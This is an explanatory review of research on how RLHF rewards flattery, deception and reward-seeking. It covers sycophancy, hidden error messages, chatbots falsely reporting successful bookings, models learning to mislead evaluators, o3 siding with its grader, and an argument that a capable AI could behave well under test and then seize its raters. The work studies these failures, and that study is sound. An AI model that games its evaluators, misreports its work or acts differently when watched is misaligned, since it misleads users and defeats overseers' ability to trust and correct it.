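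*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of this for sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user's false belief. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can raise the reward for agreement relative to correction.

Their measure of the bias is the average log odds that the agreeing answer wins these mixed comparisons. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers are mild and win 60% of the time, while the tenth is outrageous and wins 1% of the time. Evaluators then choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time, but the average log odds are about −0.1, so the reward model gives correcting answers a higher average reward.

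### From rare to common

A tactic with a one-sided advantage can spread even if the model rarely uses it at first. Under the formula for the best model, a bonus of 1 logit multiplies the odds of the tactic by e^(1/β). If the model starts by using the tactic in 0.1% of answers, light training (β = 1) raises that to 0.27%, and heavy training (β = 0.1) raises it to 96%. Rarity therefore protects against the tactic only when training is light. Shapira and colleagues reach the same conclusion about light training, where the change is proportional to p(1 − p) and p is the starting probability.

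Rejection sampling can spread a tactic quickly if developers repeat it. Suppose the model writes ten answers per prompt, an answer with the tactic always wins, and fine-tuning makes the tactic as common as it was among the winners. If 0.1% of answers use the tactic at first, the share rises to 1% after one round, 9.5% after two, 63% after three, and nearly 100% after four. Real training wouldn't follow these figures exactly, and a tactic that never appears in the model's answers can't be selected.

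*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses a more general form of the problem. In its model, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. The corruption might come from a software bug, a faulty sensor or a deceived supervisor. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

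Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 situations, and only the shower is corrupt, with a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1. A robot that chose at random would pick the shower 0.1% of the time. The average error across all the situations is only 0.001, but a robot that chose the highest observed reward would pick the shower every time, unless another situation also scored 1.

Knowing that some rewards are corrupt may not help an agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent trying to maximise its best estimate of the true reward can do as badly as one that treats every reward as accurate, even if at most two situations are corrupt and good ones are plentiful. This is because the agent can't tell from the rewards alone which ones to distrust.

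One partial remedy is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among all situations scoring above a high threshold instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, the threshold that gives the best guarantee is 0.968. Under the paper's assumptions, at least 3.2% of situations pass this threshold, so at most about one in 32 of those is corrupt. The agent then loses at most 0.06 per step on average, whereas the other two agents could lose nearly 1. The guarantee depends on good situations being much more common than corrupt ones, so it would be of little use to a developer whose highest-scoring answers were mostly manipulative.

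Judgments made from outside the corrupt situation offer better protection. For example, someone in the kitchen can tell the robot the true value of standing in the shower. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a fact-checker who sees an answer's claims without the flattery. A direct comparison doesn't provide this protection, because the evaluator reads the flattering answer before she chooses.

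### Changes that last

A model's influence on its evaluators can also affect later comparisons. Suppose a chatbot writes so many bulleted answers that its evaluators start to find plain paragraphs careless. That change can reverse their preference between two later answers that played no part in causing it, as it did for the rater whose weights drifted from accuracy towards formatting. Evaluators might instead get tired of bullets, which would shift later comparisons towards plain paragraphs.

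Whether training encourages a model to change its evaluator's taste depends on which rewards the model gets credit for. Suppose an answer loses 0.2 points but shifts the evaluator's taste so that ten later answers gain 0.1 points each. If each answer is rewarded only for its own score, as in ordinary chatbot training, the 0.2-point loss discourages that answer. If the model gets credit for all eleven answers, it gains 0.8 points, and training encourages the shift. Even when each answer is rewarded only for its own score, an accidental shift in taste will affect all later comparisons.

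The studies below test whether training finds one-sided influences. None of them followed real evaluators to see whether their values changed, so they don't test this step.

### People misled by trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge small models, with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers in one task, and wrote programs in the other. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and the other was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest of its automatic tests. A pilot study had shown that people check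 programs in a similar way, using a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right but substantially changed the evaluators' judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
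|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

If correctness stayed the same, the extra approval went almost entirely to wrong outputs. They contributed about 8, 11 and 14 points to the rise in approval in the three settings, while right outputs contributed about 1, −5 and 0. These figures follow from the approval and error rates, since approving a wrong output raises both rates and approving a right one raises approval but lowers error. The pattern fits an output-specific error rather than a general rise in leniency, which could also have raised approval because evaluators judged one output at a time.

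Evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how this happened. The reading models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the evaluator could easily see it was wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

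Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the reading passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that this left 86% to 88% of the questions without the information needed to answer them. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

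Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed near 50% in the original experiment. They conclude that the missing text caused the original result.

However, when they kept the newer model but put the missing-text problems back, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls. So the choice of model or the other changes must have mattered too. They also didn't repeat the human study, so a model whose accuracy stayed near chance might still have become more persuasive. The models in Wen and colleagues' study did mislead evaluators, but they had little chance to earn rewards by being right, so the study can't show how often well-run training has this effect.

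### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Evaluators often miss information even when the code works properly. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands but show its user only a short summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF teaches when evaluators judge from such partial views. They assume that an evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares the outcomes she expects. Under this assumption, RLHF rewards the AI for how good its work looks to her.

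In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −3 and an untouched computer is worth 0. If the evaluator sees an error, she values the work at −3. If she sees no error, she might think there's an 80% chance that the agent did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, and value the work at −0.6. If one failed installation shows its error and another hides it, she then prefers the second 92% of the time. A more suspicious evaluator, who took a blank record as proof of a hidden failure, would give the agent no advantage for hiding the error.

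Lang and colleagues say a model shows deceptive inflation when it makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification when it gives up some real value to make a good impression, for example by filling its record with needless detail. They prove that when what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, a model trained to look best to her is either truly the best or shows at least one of these faults.

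The evaluator in this theory never changes her standards, and she may be reasoning sensibly from what she can see. She isn't careless, harsh or flattered. Comparing two outputs doesn't correct her error, because each output determines the evidence she sees about it.

If developers know what evaluators believe about the parts they can't see, they can build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true values up to a constant, which is harmless. In other cases, the evaluators' choices don't contain enough information. Showing evaluators more of what the agent did seems safer than modeling their guesses.

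### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used KTO, which learns from labels on single answers, so an answer could earn a reward just because the user was in a generally good mood.

In one setting, the chatbot's travel-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. The main starting model already had safety training and mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This supports the claim that training can make rare tactics common.

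The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details in their prompts and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Ratings from the other 98% did not prevent this because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart and learned separately how to answer each. A test on typical users would miss the harmful behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful answers.

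Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of their trips. In the therapy-like setting, mixing in safety data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training data.

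Direct comparisons wouldn't have solved the problem, because a user who wants encouragement would still choose the encouraging answer over the honest one.

The users were language models instructed how to react, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. They also note that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general. Raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, because their messages contain information about them. In exploratory runs, the researchers rewarded conversations of up to ten steps, where a lasting influence might have earned more reward, but training was too unstable to show more harm than in short conversations.

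### Deployed chatbots

The best-known public case is an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

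This makes users' ratings a plausible cause of the flattery, but it doesn't show how much they contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison with the ratings removed. The accounts also don't show that ChatGPT had altered anyone's judgment, since users may have liked agreement all along. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, while a trial with a small number of users went well. The trial was a poor check because it relied on users' approval, which the model had already learned from.

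In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for the bias in about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. They had a language model describe how the two answers in each pair differed, then estimated which differences predicted the rater's choice. With truthfulness and other qualities held equal, raters were more likely to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

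This is more direct evidence about evaluators than the GPT-4o case, but it is still a correlation. The agreeing answers may have been better in some way that the list of differences didn't include. The people who judged the answers had also written the prompts, so they may have enjoyed the agreement or sincerely shared the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would be weaker if someone else judged the answers. They haven't tested this, but a developer could do so by having both the prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs.

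Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in finished reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreement earned the higher average reward. When they had a chatbot write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and decreased on the others. The scores can't be used to determine whether the reward models learned to favour agreement because the raters preferred it or because the models generalised badly from sound choices.

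Public voting has a similar problem with style. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena's *Does Style Matter?* added length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model of the site's votes. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some smaller models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others rose.

The votes can't show whether people like length for its own sake, because a longer answer may also be more complete. If it is, adjusting for length removes some real quality along with the bias.

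### The argument that biased ratings are lethal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so the best explanation of their ratings includes those mistakes. In his view, an AI that learned the ratings perfectly and maximised them perfectly would kill the raters.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a LessWrong dialogue, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be so dangerous. The other replies that slight errors are fine if the model is "approximately-correct everywhere". For example, if every rating is within half a point of the truth, the highest-rated option can be at most one point worse than the best. The danger comes from options whose ratings are very wrong, even if there are only a few.

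According to the reply, human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations, and a powerful AI would seek those situations out. Whenever the ratings and people's real interests differ during training, aiming at the ratings earns more reward than serving those interests, so the AI may learn to aim at the rating process itself. Once it had enough power, it might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button.

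The questioner objects that training would punish such behavior. The other participant answers that an AI with a good model of its training would behave well in a simulated test, because the real raters outside the simulation would punish bad behavior. Once it could control the real raters, it would act differently. The questioner suggests that simpler rules learned early, such as not hurting people, might survive. The other participant expects a very capable AI to rely less on such rules and more on planning, but admits that this depends on how the technology develops. The questioner comes to see the argument as a good guess about something likely to bring surprises.

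A commenter argues that extreme optimisation need not fail, even when ratings contain large errors. Suppose a rating is the sum of an option's true value and an independent error. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, an extremely high rating probably reflects a high true value, and selecting harder keeps finding better options. The commenter and a colleague, Drake Thomas, have proved versions of this.

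Another commenter replies that the error is unlikely to be independent of the true value, and the first agrees that independence is the weakest assumption. It is especially doubtful when the model manipulates the evaluator. For example, a false claim that a booking succeeded gets a high rating and has a low true value for the same reason.

### Models that follow the grader

Researchers have begun to test whether training makes a model target the rating process. This is hard to observe because a model that optimizes for its grader's approval and one that optimizes for doing the job well behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing a model's beliefs about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents.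 One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other swapped these preferences.

Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
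|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader much more strongly, whichever behaviour the grader was supposed to reward. Tests on coding style showed a similar trend on average. Later versions increasingly followed the grader when the documents described a conflict between its preferences and those of users or developers, but the results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

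Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to give the model the beliefs because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may suspect it is being tested. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so much. Comparing the two copies should remove most of that effect. The o3 results come from a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

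The experiment doesn't show a model manipulating a person or show that faulty evaluators caused the habit. A model could learn to follow its grader even if all the grader's judgments were correct. But the habit would make any later fault in the grader more dangerous. An ordinary model has to produce a flattering or deceptive answer by chance before training can reinforce it, while a model that follows its grader could exploit a weakness as soon as it learned of it.
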